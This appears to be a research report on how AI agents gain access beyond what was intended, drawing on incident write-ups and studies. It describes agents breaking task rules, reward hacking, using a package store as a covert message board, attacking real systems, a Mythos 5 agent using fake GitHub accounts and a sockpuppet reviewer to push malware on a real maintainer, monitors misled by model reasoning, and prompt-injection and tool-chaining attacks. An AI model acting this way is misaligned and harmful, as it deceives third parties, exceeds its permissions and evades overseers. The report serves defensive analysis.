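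Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.4 at attacking AISI's simulated company network, yet it broke the rules about half as often. AISI thinks the details of a model's training affect its inclination to break rules as well as its ability. Task difficulty may also contribute. A weaker model gets stuck more often and so has more occasions to look for a shortcut. More capable models would therefore cheat less often even if they were just as willing to cheat when stuck.

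An AI monitor counted attempts, whether or not they worked, and AISI treats the figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some. In the most striking case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, and set off a security alarm. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure.

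Asking the models about their behaviour didn't reliably reveal the cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would break the rules and then took it anyway, so misunderstanding may explain some of the cheating but not all of it.

### Blocked tasks, long runs and training

OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident gives the clearest numbers on the effect of blocked tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved in many attempts. These made up 22% of the set, but OpenAI found that they accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

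No model had managed these tasks, but they may still have been possible. The pattern could also reflect time rather than difficulty, since an agent on an easy task finishes before it has much chance to find a message board. But the same pattern appears in three of Anthropic's four incidents, where the model had lost its target or failed to find the string there.

Anthropic also tested the effect more directly by replaying the research model's run with a new instruction, which let the model end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made it impossible. In replays from the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, it ended the task every time, within four turns. It had persisted partly because it had no acceptable way to stop. The early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to use a similar exit, but Anthropic's software didn't allow it.

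Agents allowed to reason more were also more likely to join the message board. OpenAI gave its agents different reasoning limits, some far above what its products allow. A longer run gives an agent more opportunities to find a way around its restrictions and more time to run out of legitimate ideas. A larger token budget also lets a model get further when it does attack, so raising the budget can increase both its ability to attack and its inclination to do so.

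Training may make agents more inclined to look for such routes. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, which makes similar behaviour more likely. If a task has a loophole, the model can earn the reward without doing what the developers wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking.

OpenAI reported that one agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it but had no control for setting the time. The agent explored its environment, discovered that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to take over the machine and change the time, for which it received the reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs for the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

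That model had also been in training while the first message board and the internet route through the package store were open. OpenAI believes that rewards during training probably made the agents more likely to think of using the store as a message board. An unintended route can therefore do harm even after somebody closes it, because a model may have learned to look for similar ones.

OpenAI's evidence is mostly correlational, but Anthropic ran something closer to an experiment. It built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with flaws that were easy to exploit so that the result would depend more on willingness than skill. None of its eight regular models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking attacked in 38% of runs. Since the regular Opus 4.8 never attacked, the difference in training is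 the most likely explanation.

Training can also make agents less inclined to use access that nobody meant them to have. Anthropic trains models on some deliberately impossible tasks and rewards them only for accepting that they can't finish. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind and another without them. Anthropic chose the version without them because staff found it more pleasant to use and the two had scored about the same on the alignment tests of the time. It now considers that choice a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 worse behaved.

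Anthropic couldn't trace Mythos 5's biased reasoning to one cause. Milder forms appeared in about 2% to 3% of the model's training runs and didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that rewards weren't simply reinforcing them. The bias may also come partly from the many training tasks that take place on imitation websites, where a model is usually right to assume it is in a simulation.

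### What a production setup changes

OpenAI measured a hundredfold drop in attacks on infrastructure when models ran with the instructions and software around its commercial products instead of the short, generic instructions it uses to test research models. OpenAI credits the setup of ChatGPT in one passage and that of Codex, its coding agent, in another. It calls the Codex experiments preliminary and says that the rate "can" fall this far, so the typical reduction may be smaller.

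OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so its figure can't show how much of the effect came from telling the model to stay within bounds. This matters because the instructions only influence what the model tries, while some of the software can stop an action.

Codex has an optional mode in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions. OpenAI found that, in each run it checked, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Anthropic tested a similar feature of its coding product on three of its incidents. That feature would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The last figure may be low because the reviewer had instructions to allow normal capture-the-flag activity and the attack looked like an ordinary exercise.

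In replays, Opus 4.7 usually stopped attacking the real company after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was denied again. A reviewer that reads the model's reasoning can also be misled by it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which checks transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's claims about a simulation, and about 50% when Anthropic removed those claims.

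### Limits that exist only in writing

Anthropic's prompts in the four incidents did not limit where the models could search. The statement "You have no internet access" was a false description of the network. It may have made things worse by giving the models a reason to treat every real system they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope.

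Its later experiments partly support this. In replays of Opus 4.7's attack, the model contacted the real company's systems 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system that access wasn't permitted reduced this to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read and changed nothing. A more forceful prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

The effect wore off quickly, though. In Mythos 5's run, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three turns since. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

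This result is worrying because many companies put an agent's limits in its opening instructions and then let it work for hours. But the model was already well into its plan when the reminder arrived, and a limit given at the start may keep it from forming such a plan. That would help explain why OpenAI's production instructions and software had such a large effect.

Agents don't always obey clear limits, even when those limits are set from the start. OpenAI clearly instructed agents in ExploitGym to use only the vulnerability in their task, and hundreds of them ignored the instruction. The models in AISI's tests also broke explicit rules.

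A written limit can make an agent less likely to use access it wasn't meant to have, but it doesn't remove that access. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent tasks a day and its agents respect a written limit in 99.9% of them. The company should expect about one breach a day, and if the runs are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%. The damage a breach can do depends on what the agent can reach, which the written limit doesn't change.

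## Can an agent gain access through people?

An agent that can only send messages can still gain access if somebody who receives them approves a change, resets a password or opens a file. In July 2026, an agent in a test at AISI tried to get malicious code into a public software project by using false identities to pressure the maintainer. Nobody had told it to deceive people. The maintainer refused the code, but a stranger ran it in an isolated environment to check it, which briefly gave the agent access to that environment.

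### What people add to an agent's reach

Access rules usually leave some decisions to people. A help desk resets passwords, a manager approves access requests, and a reviewer decides whether a proposed change goes into a program. These people have permissions the agent lacks, and part of their job is to use them when asked.

| What a person does | What the agent can gain | Does its own list of permissions change? |
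|---|---|---|
| Grants a request for access | A new permission | Yes |
| Resets a password for someone the agent is impersonating | Everything that account may do | No |
| Approves a code change | Whatever the program may do wherever it runs | No |
| Opens a file the agent sent | Whatever programs may do under that person's account | No |

An administrator who compares the agent's permissions before and after will notice only the granted request.

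An agent can sometimes gain access through people without deceiving them. The sales manager's travel agent writes to the finance clerk from the manager's real address, and the clerk has good reason to help. Deception matters more when the agent has no standing with the person it writes to.

A reviewer who approves every request acts like Alice in Miller's example, giving the agent authority that isn't listed in any access rule. But people are less predictable than programs. A reviewer may refuse a clumsy request and approve a well-written one, so an agent that writes better may gain more access through the same reviewer.

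### False identities in a public project

To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI tested seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, which took place in ten of those runs between July 25 and 28.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
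| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went outside the scope in about one run in five, but it tried to deceive people less often than that. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single agent.

That agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small simulated network. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent's attempts within the rules failed, and that it then noticed a machine in the network contacting GitHub, a site where developers share code. It searched GitHub for the project that the machine might be downloading and picked one whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It chose that project partly because the domain in one developer's email address happened to appear in the test network's records, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted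 real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*.

Anyone with a GitHub account can propose a change to a public project, but a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent got around the site's sign-up checks, opened an account and proposed a change containing malicious code, which it tried to persuade the maintainer to accept. It also emailed two developers under invented names. Some of the emails carried malicious downloads, which SC Media describes as an attempt to get GitHub credentials so that the agent could accept the change itself.

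Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas who had no part in the test, warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent altered the code to look harmless, argued with him and kept urging the maintainer to accept the change. It then used a second account to pose as an independent user who had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning from AISI's technical paper. The summary shows that the model planned the second account's comment to look like independent feedback.

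Demir told Reuters that he began to doubt his own conclusion after reading the replies from both accounts, including the false second opinion, and he didn't realise he was arguing with an AI agent. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help assess it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request for security reasons.

Although the agent's main plan failed, it briefly gained access to a stranger's isolated environment because he ran its code, which he did out of suspicion. The isolation limited what the agent could reach. Had he run the code on his everyday computer, the agent might have reached his files and credentials.

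If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, it wouldn't have solved the agent's task, because the project had no connection to the test network. It would, however, have become part of software that strangers could install. An agent that is wrong about how systems are connected can still gain access to people and machines that have nothing to do with its goal.

AISI's security staff noticed the activity on July 28, when monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

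### The conditions of the test

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and they didn't break out of a sandbox. The same connection let them register accounts and write to strangers. The network rules permitted far more than AISI's scope allowed, and the agents' reach extended to the people they could contact.

AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. It hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering, because the instruction had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. There was no live monitoring of the runs.

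Some of the tasks were also misconfigured. According to SC Media, agents on the newer, harder range received instructions written for the older one, and Constantin reports that these wrongly ruled out the intended route. That made the task very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules. Agents in other tests also tended to leave their scope in that situation. AISI doesn't think the misconfiguration fully explains what happened, because in some runs an agent behaved this way even with the instructions it needed.

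OpenAI (2026) gave its own account of the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, both in a single run, and described no attempt to persuade anyone. In one, the model used a GitHub credential that another company's agent had left in public, tried to get around account-recovery and request limits, and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code meant for a program on the range, but the setup didn't work, and OpenAI knows of no outside system that contacted the server.

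OpenAI adds that the written instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but didn't explain what use of the internet was allowed.

Experts disagreed about how much the incident showed. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, took it more seriously because agents from several developers had chosen routes that nobody authorised. Mitchell's point explains the hacking better than the choice of target, since the instructions had named the networks to attack.

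Some of these conditions matter more than others to what an agent can reach. The missing filters and the misconfigured task made an agent more likely to try to deceive someone, but did not affect whether the maintainer would believe it. A person faces the same decision whether a message comes from an agent with every safeguard in place or the same message comes from a criminal's agent with none.

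### Whether the agent took the maintainer for a real person

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed AISI's incident in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026), much as Anthropic had done with its own incidents.

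When a task involves more text than a model can handle at once, the software has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change and added information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the scope.

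With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but human developers use these assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues found that all the clearly invalid reasons pointed towards the maintainer being simulated, the same bias that Anthropic had found.

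Six of the seven models in this experiment, of which Mythos 5 was the worst, often went ahead in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. A company therefore can't rely on an agent's answer to a direct question to predict what it will do to the people it writes to.

### Attempts by other models in simulation

The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed available. Another AI model simulated the websites and the people. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

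| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The rate rose with each newer OpenAI model. Among Anthropic's models, it peaked with Mythos 5 and was close to zero in those released later. That fall may be less reassuring because the later models were much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested. GPT-6 Astra's rate may overstate what it would do to people it takes to be real, because it wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

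These percentages measure attempts. Another model plays the maintainer and decides whether to accept the code, so the exercise can't show how often real maintainers would be fooled.

In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) report that runs often ended before the agent reached a person, while it was still trying to create a false identity. It couldn't solve a simulated CAPTCHA or get a disposable email address. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave up on an attack, the main reason in their written reasoning was also a practical barrier, not the harm the attack would do.

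Sign-up checks therefore helped contain these agents. An office agent doesn't face them, because its employer has given it a working mail account, often under an employee's name. Its messages also come from an address that colleagues already trust. Permission to send mail removes the step at which many of the simulated attacks stopped, even though it looks minor in a list of permissions.

An explicit limit also helped. In the ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra was most likely to misbehave, Souly and colleagues added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and the most severe behaviour fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The instruction that AISI left out in July might therefore have made a large difference.

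### Approval requests from an agent to its own user

Many agents ask their user for approval before taking a risky action. The user is then in much the same position as the maintainer, except that the request comes from the user's own agent, usually with the agent's description of the action.

Much of an agent's reach can depend on the user who approves its requests. For 86% of the outcomes that Chen and colleagues found possible in Gemini CLI's default mode, the remaining barrier was whether the user would read the request and sometimes refuse it.

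Souly and colleagues tested how agents respond to meaningless approval. Their software answered every question from the model with the same automatic message, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. In the ten most provocative scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs and treated the automatic reply as permission in 44%, sometimes after writing that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

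A busy user who types "go ahead" without reading the question gives the agent about as much information as that automatic message. The experiment shows that an agent can treat an empty reply as authorisation for something its operator never considered. It doesn't measure how often people give such replies, and because its scenarios were chosen to provoke bad behaviour, it can't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

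Users will probably approve some requests carelessly. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. The user will see a harmful request about once every 20 working days and approve hundreds of harmless ones in between, which is poor practice for spotting a harmful one. If the user catches 95% of harmful requests, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the first 20 will get through, assuming the chances are independent. An agent that rewords a refused request gets extra chances at approval sooner.

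Checking properly also takes much longer than clicking. Demir had to run the suspicious code in isolation and get help assessing it before he was sure. In the simulated attacks, the agents often described their proposed changes misleadingly and sometimes concealed the harmful part. A person could therefore read a description carefully and still approve a change that differed from it.

### Testing the whole route from message to access

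AISI's incident was one determined attempt on one project, and its simulations involved no real people, so neither can be used to estimate how often such attempts succeed. Demir's moment of doubt is evidence that a false second opinion can work even on someone already suspicious, but it is a single case.

A proper test would start several models from the same account, whose only useful permission would be to send messages. It would need a consenting organisation and a harmless stand-in for malicious code. Employees would have to know that tests take place but not when, because knowing the timing would make them suspicious and distort the results.

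The researchers would then assign employees at random to receive requests from an agent, requests from a human tester, or ordinary legitimate requests. The human tester provides a baseline for the agent's skill. Without the legitimate requests, a department that refused everything would look perfectly secure, even though its staff couldn't do their work.

Access gained is a better measure than the number of people who reply or click, because one administrator's mistake may open the whole network, while a trainee who opens a file may be able to read almost nothing. A click rate can't simply be multiplied by a cyber range score either, since the people who are easiest to persuade may not have useful permissions. The ability being tested includes finding someone who has those permissions and can be persuaded.

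The test should also let people warn each other. If an agent writes to 50 employees and each independently has a 3% chance of doing what it asks, the chance that at least one complies is 78%. Now suppose that the agent writes to them one at a time, each employee also has a 10% chance of reporting the message, and the first report shuts the agent down. Its chance of success falls to 23%, although each employee who receives the message is as likely to comply as before.

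## How do separate tools and borrowed credentials add up to wider access?

An agent can gain wider access without breaking into anything or deceiving anyone, because its tools may do together what none of them can do alone, and it may be working with somebody else's rights. In November, The Hacker News (2025) reported a test in which AppOmni, a company that secures business software, set up a user who could create support tickets but couldn't read other people's. Text in one of the user's tickets led an administrator's AI agents to copy a confidential ticket into it. The agents had permission for every step, and ServiceNow, whose platform they ran on, said the behaviour was intended.

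### Two harmless tools

Suppose a company gives an agent one tool that reads files on a private drive, so it can answer questions about them, and another that fetches web pages, so it can look up prices. An administrator approves each tool for that purpose. Although neither tool could do it alone and nobody approved it, the agent can now send the files to anyone who runs a web server, because a request for a web page can include text from a file.

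Access can also widen by accident. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to prepare a summary for executives. It reads a salary spreadsheet, looks up industry figures on the web, summarises both and emails the result to a mailing list. Each action is permitted, but together they send out salary data that was for internal use only. The paper calls this permission laundering.

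The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. *Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts them for skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. The paper treats a skill as a set of capabilities and counts every order in which an agent could use some or all of them, each at most once. A skill with two capabilities allows four such sequences. Two such skills with no capabilities in common allow 64, but a reviewer who checks the skills separately considers only eight of those.

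Most of the other 56 sequences will usually be harmless or useless. But although a pair is safe only if each skill is safe, two safe skills may still make an unsafe pair. Zhou and colleagues also found pairs of unmodified public skills that could do something malicious together. The agent got no extra permissions in these tests.

### How often safe skills make an unsafe pair

Public skill marketplaces usually scan each skill separately. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how much this misses. They downloaded 1,520 skills from the ClawHub marketplace and used software to list which of eight capabilities each one had, such as reading files or sending data over a network. They also defined ten dangerous combinations of capabilities.

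Of the 1,520 skills, 651 contained none of these combinations. The software flagged 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills as containing a dangerous combination. A person checked a sample of 200 flagged pairs with help from two language models, and only about 18% held up after weighting for how common each combination was. On one further assumption, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 4% of all the pairs are risky.

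Even if only 4% of pairs are risky, someone with many skills can have several risky pairs. *CompoSkill* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that users typically install 10 to 20 skills for their job. Twenty skills make 190 pairs, so a user who picked 20 of the 651 at random would have about eight risky pairs on average. Real users don't choose at random, and skills for the same job may be more likely to combine, in both useful and risky ways.

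Wang and colleagues then asked models to use one of the dangerous combinations, downloading a program and running it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did both in 36 of 39 trials. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused.

A further test kept the request the same and changed only which skills the agent had. The agent complied most often, in 17 of 18 trials, when it had no skills. Its ordinary tools were probably enough to carry out the request. An agent with a command line can already read files, contact servers and run programs, so removing a few skills may do little to reduce what it can reach.

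### Tests of harmful sequences

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents notice when a series of harmless steps leads to a harmful result. Software wrote the 483 test cases, each a sequence of two to six tool calls in which every call except the last looked harmless by itself. The software also ran each sequence in a simulated setting, such as a bank or an office, to check that it worked.

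The agent then received a made-up conversation in which it had already carried out all the earlier steps. A second model, playing the user, had up to three messages to get it to carry out the last one. On average, the eight models tested carried out the last step in 91.2% of cases, and GPT-4.1 did in 93.4%. Magistral Small had the lowest rate, 77.8%, partly because it sometimes wasn't able to finish the step, though it rarely refused.

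These rates overstate the effect of the sequence. On a subset of 390 cases, asking for the last step with no earlier conversation worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full method. The attacker also knew which files and tools the agent had, and GPT-4.1 both wrote the test cases and judged the results. Li and colleagues ran a smaller test on real file and browser tools, in which the attacker saw only descriptions of the tools. In that test, GPT-4.1 completed the harmful task in 35.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% when the attacker hadn't prepared a sequence.

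In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on newer models and compared it with prompt injection. In their method, the agent's own user asks for one harmless step at a time, whereas in prompt injection an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent reads over several steps.

| Model | Success with harmless steps from the user | Success with injected instructions |
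|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 96% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 95% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 0% |

Injected instructions succeeded 80% of the time with GPT-4o and 22% with GPT-5.1, but the success rate for harmless steps hardly changed. One likely reason is that safety training teaches models to recognise harmful requests, and none of these steps looks harmful on its own.

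Newer models may be improving at this too. Without added protection, the attacks in *ChainCaps* succeeded 68% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 25% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rates were 32% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 54% for GPT-5.1. These rates can't be compared directly with those in *AgentLAB* because the tasks differ, and neither set covers the models companies were deploying by late 2026.

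An attacker doesn't need to know exactly which tools an agent has. Liu and colleagues built tasks for 76 job roles and hid instructions in them. When the attacker knew which skills the user had installed, the agent connected those skills into the intended sequence in up to 83.3% of cases. When the attacker knew only the user's occupation and guessed the skills from a public marketplace, the figure was up to 80.6%. Forming the sequence didn't always cause the harm, and attacks that needed more than three skills worked less often.

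All these studies measure how often someone can get an agent to use access that its tools already provide, not how well an agent could find such a combination by itself.

### The compiler and the billing file

An agent can also get wider access by acting with someone else's rights. Hardy published the classic example, the confused deputy, in October 1988, about eleven years after the events took place at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

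Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. A customer could name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used. It stored them in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in that directory.

The directory also held Tymshare's billing file. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the output file for debugging information. The compiler had permission to write to the billing file, though the customer did not, so it overwrote the file and Tymshare lost its billing information.

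The code that wrote the debugging information was correct originally, but it became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. To notice the problem, somebody would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy explains why the obvious repairs don't work. The compiler couldn't refuse to write outside the customer's directory, because customers had good reasons to put output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse to write to its own directory either, because some people had legitimate access to files there. Blocking the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have had to update the list of blocked files whenever a new sensitive file appeared.

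The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file also grew until they contained 14 "ands" and "ors". Hardy's solution was to give a program each file together with the right to use it, as in the safer of Miller and Shapiro's two ways of copying a file.

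### An agent that runs with its creator's rights

Many agents have a worse form of Tymshare's problem. The compiler took a file name from the customer and did one thing with it, whereas an agent takes requests in ordinary language and may use any of its tools to carry them out.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets employees build agents and share them with colleagues. Microsoft (2026) warns that if such an agent logs in with its maker's credentials, everyone who uses it inherits the maker's permissions. Suppose a payroll manager builds an agent to answer questions about holiday allowances, connects it to the payroll system under her own login and shares it with the whole company. A colleague who asks it about someone's salary may get an answer, even though that colleague has no access of their own to the payroll system.

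Makers often choose this setting because it is convenient during testing, and it stays in place when they publish the agent. Copilot Studio now uses each user's own credentials for tools by default and warns makers who change this. Microsoft has also described a control that lets administrators forbid makers' credentials.

The security company Tenable showed that a user needs little skill to exploit an agent with too much access. It built an AI travel agent in Copilot Studio and gave it a file of invented customers and card numbers. With a few simple prompts, its researchers got other customers' card details and reduced the price of a holiday to $0. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* attributes this to overly broad permissions and the agent's loose interpretation of instructions, not to a flaw in Microsoft's code.

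### An agent that inherits an employee's unused permissions

An agent that logs in as an employee can do everything her account allows, including things she has never done and may not know she can do. For example, she might have kept access to an old project's files after changing teams. This does little harm if she has forgotten about it, but an agent that gets stuck on a task may look for other files and find the old project's.

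Nobody has good public figures on how many permissions go unused. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) found that workers used less than 4% of their permissions over 90 days. If that were right, an agent with an employee's login would typically hold at least 25 times as many permissions as the employee uses in a quarter. But Oso sells software for controlling agents' permissions, and the report's page still has placeholder text in one of the findings sections, so the number deserves little weight.

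An agent's permissions in separate systems can also combine to give it wider access. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, support tickets and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent combine information from different systems and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole.

Anyone who steals a credential gains this access too. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) describes a flaw that could have exposed the tokens OpenAI's coding agent used to log in to GitHub. Phantom Labs, the research arm of the security company BeyondTrust, discovered the flaw. A thief could then have done whatever the stolen token allowed, which in some companies covers many projects. OpenAI fixed the flaw and limited what the tokens allow and how long they last.

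### An agent that passes a request to a more powerful one

AppOmni tested two ServiceNow agents, neither of which was dangerous by itself. One summarised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, put instructions in a low-privileged user's ticket. When an administrator asked the first agent to work on the ticket, it called on the second, which copied confidential text into the ticket, where that user could read it.

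The agents had the administrator's rights because, on this platform, agents normally run with the rights of whoever starts the conversation. The person who wrote the ticket couldn't influence those rights and didn't need to. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user an administrator's role.

The first agent could easily find the second because ServiceNow, by default, put agents that shared a chat channel into the same team and let them discover each other. After Costello reported the problem, ServiceNow made its documentation clearer. Companies could prevent the attack by separating the agents or requiring a person to approve changes.

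An administrator who checked each agent's tools would have seen that the first agent couldn't change records. But that agent could ask for help from another that could, just as Bob could ask Alice to write to the file.

### Prompt injection as borrowed access

Tymshare's customer needed an account and the name of the billing file, but an outsider who uses prompt injection may need neither, because the agent already has an account and can search for the file.

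This works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one sequence of tokens. As Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the model can't reliably distinguish the operator's instructions from instructions in the material. If an agent reads incoming email, anyone who can send it an email can add instructions to that sequence.

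The sales manager's travel agent can read the shared drive and send mail from her account. A stranger could email her an instruction to find next year's price list and send it to him. If the agent obeys, the stranger has in effect read the shared drive, even though he has no account at the company and isn't on the drive's access list.

The company can't revoke the attacker's permissions, because he has none. It can only change what the agent reads, what the agent can do or how likely the agent is to obey him. The company's logs may not help much, because they will show the agent logging in with valid credentials and using a tool it was permitted to use. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to check who an agent is acting for, since a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised.

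The outsider's access is less dependable than the agent's own, because the agent may ignore the instruction. In AgentLAB, a single injected message worked against GPT-5.1 in only about 2% of cases and never against Claude Sonnet 4.5. But an outsider can easily send many emails. If each had an independent 2% chance of working, sending 50 would give a 64% chance of at least one success. That estimate is probably too high, because an agent that recognises one such message will often recognise the next. However, spreading the instructions over several steps raised the success rate against GPT-5.1 about tenfold.

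A more capable agent may be harder for the outsider to trick, as the newer models in AgentLAB mostly were, but if it does obey the outsider, it can do more with the access it has.

### Which combinations are dangerous?

In June 2025, Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, proposed a simple test based on three properties he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent can follow them to fetch the private data and send it out.

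The company's file reader and web fetcher together have all three properties. The file reader provides the private data. The web fetcher brings in pages that anyone could have written, and its requests can carry data out. A single tool can also have all three, as in Willison's example of a GitHub tool that could read public comments, access private projects and publish changes.

He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this kind of weakness, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Slack. The companies promptly fixed almost all of the weaknesses, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But a user who connects tools from several suppliers can create a combination that none of them has checked.

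Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a rule for developers. Until they can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things. The Rule of Two still applies to an agent that can delete a customer database but can't send data out, even though that agent lacks the full trifecta.

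Both tests are easy to use because they don't require a developer to draw an attack graph. But they are designed for attacks by outsiders, so an agent can pass them and still cause harm by itself. If the agent that summarised salaries had skipped the web search and read only trusted files, it would have had just two of the properties but still emailed the salaries to the wrong people. Meta says its rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

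A developer also has to know what the agent can actually do. In July, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be able to communicate externally only to install packages, but they reached the internet through the package store. A developer who applies the Rule of Two to an agent's permissions instead of its reach may count only two properties in an agent that has all three.

### Access that comes with the setup and access that takes ingenuity

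Colleagues could get salary answers from the payroll manager's agent because its login gives it access to them, so replacing its model with a weaker one wouldn't prevent this. In other cases, a company could test how much an agent's own ability contributes by giving the same login and tools to a weaker model, or to an ordinary employee, and seeing how much of the extra access remains.

| Case | Source of the extra access | Would a much weaker agent have it? |
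|---|---|---|
| An agent using its maker's credentials | The login | Yes |
| Tenable's travel agent | Broad permissions on one file | Yes |
| AppOmni's ServiceNow test | An administrator's rights and default settings | Probably |
| The five-step path on AISI's cloud platform | Flaws that nobody had put together | Probably not |
| Public web services that OpenAI's agents combined | A combination the agents devised | Probably not |

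In the last case, the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reports that its agents combined publicly available web services in unexpected ways to relay requests they couldn't make themselves and return the answers. Claude did something similar but simpler when it used link shorteners to get around a limit on fetching pages.

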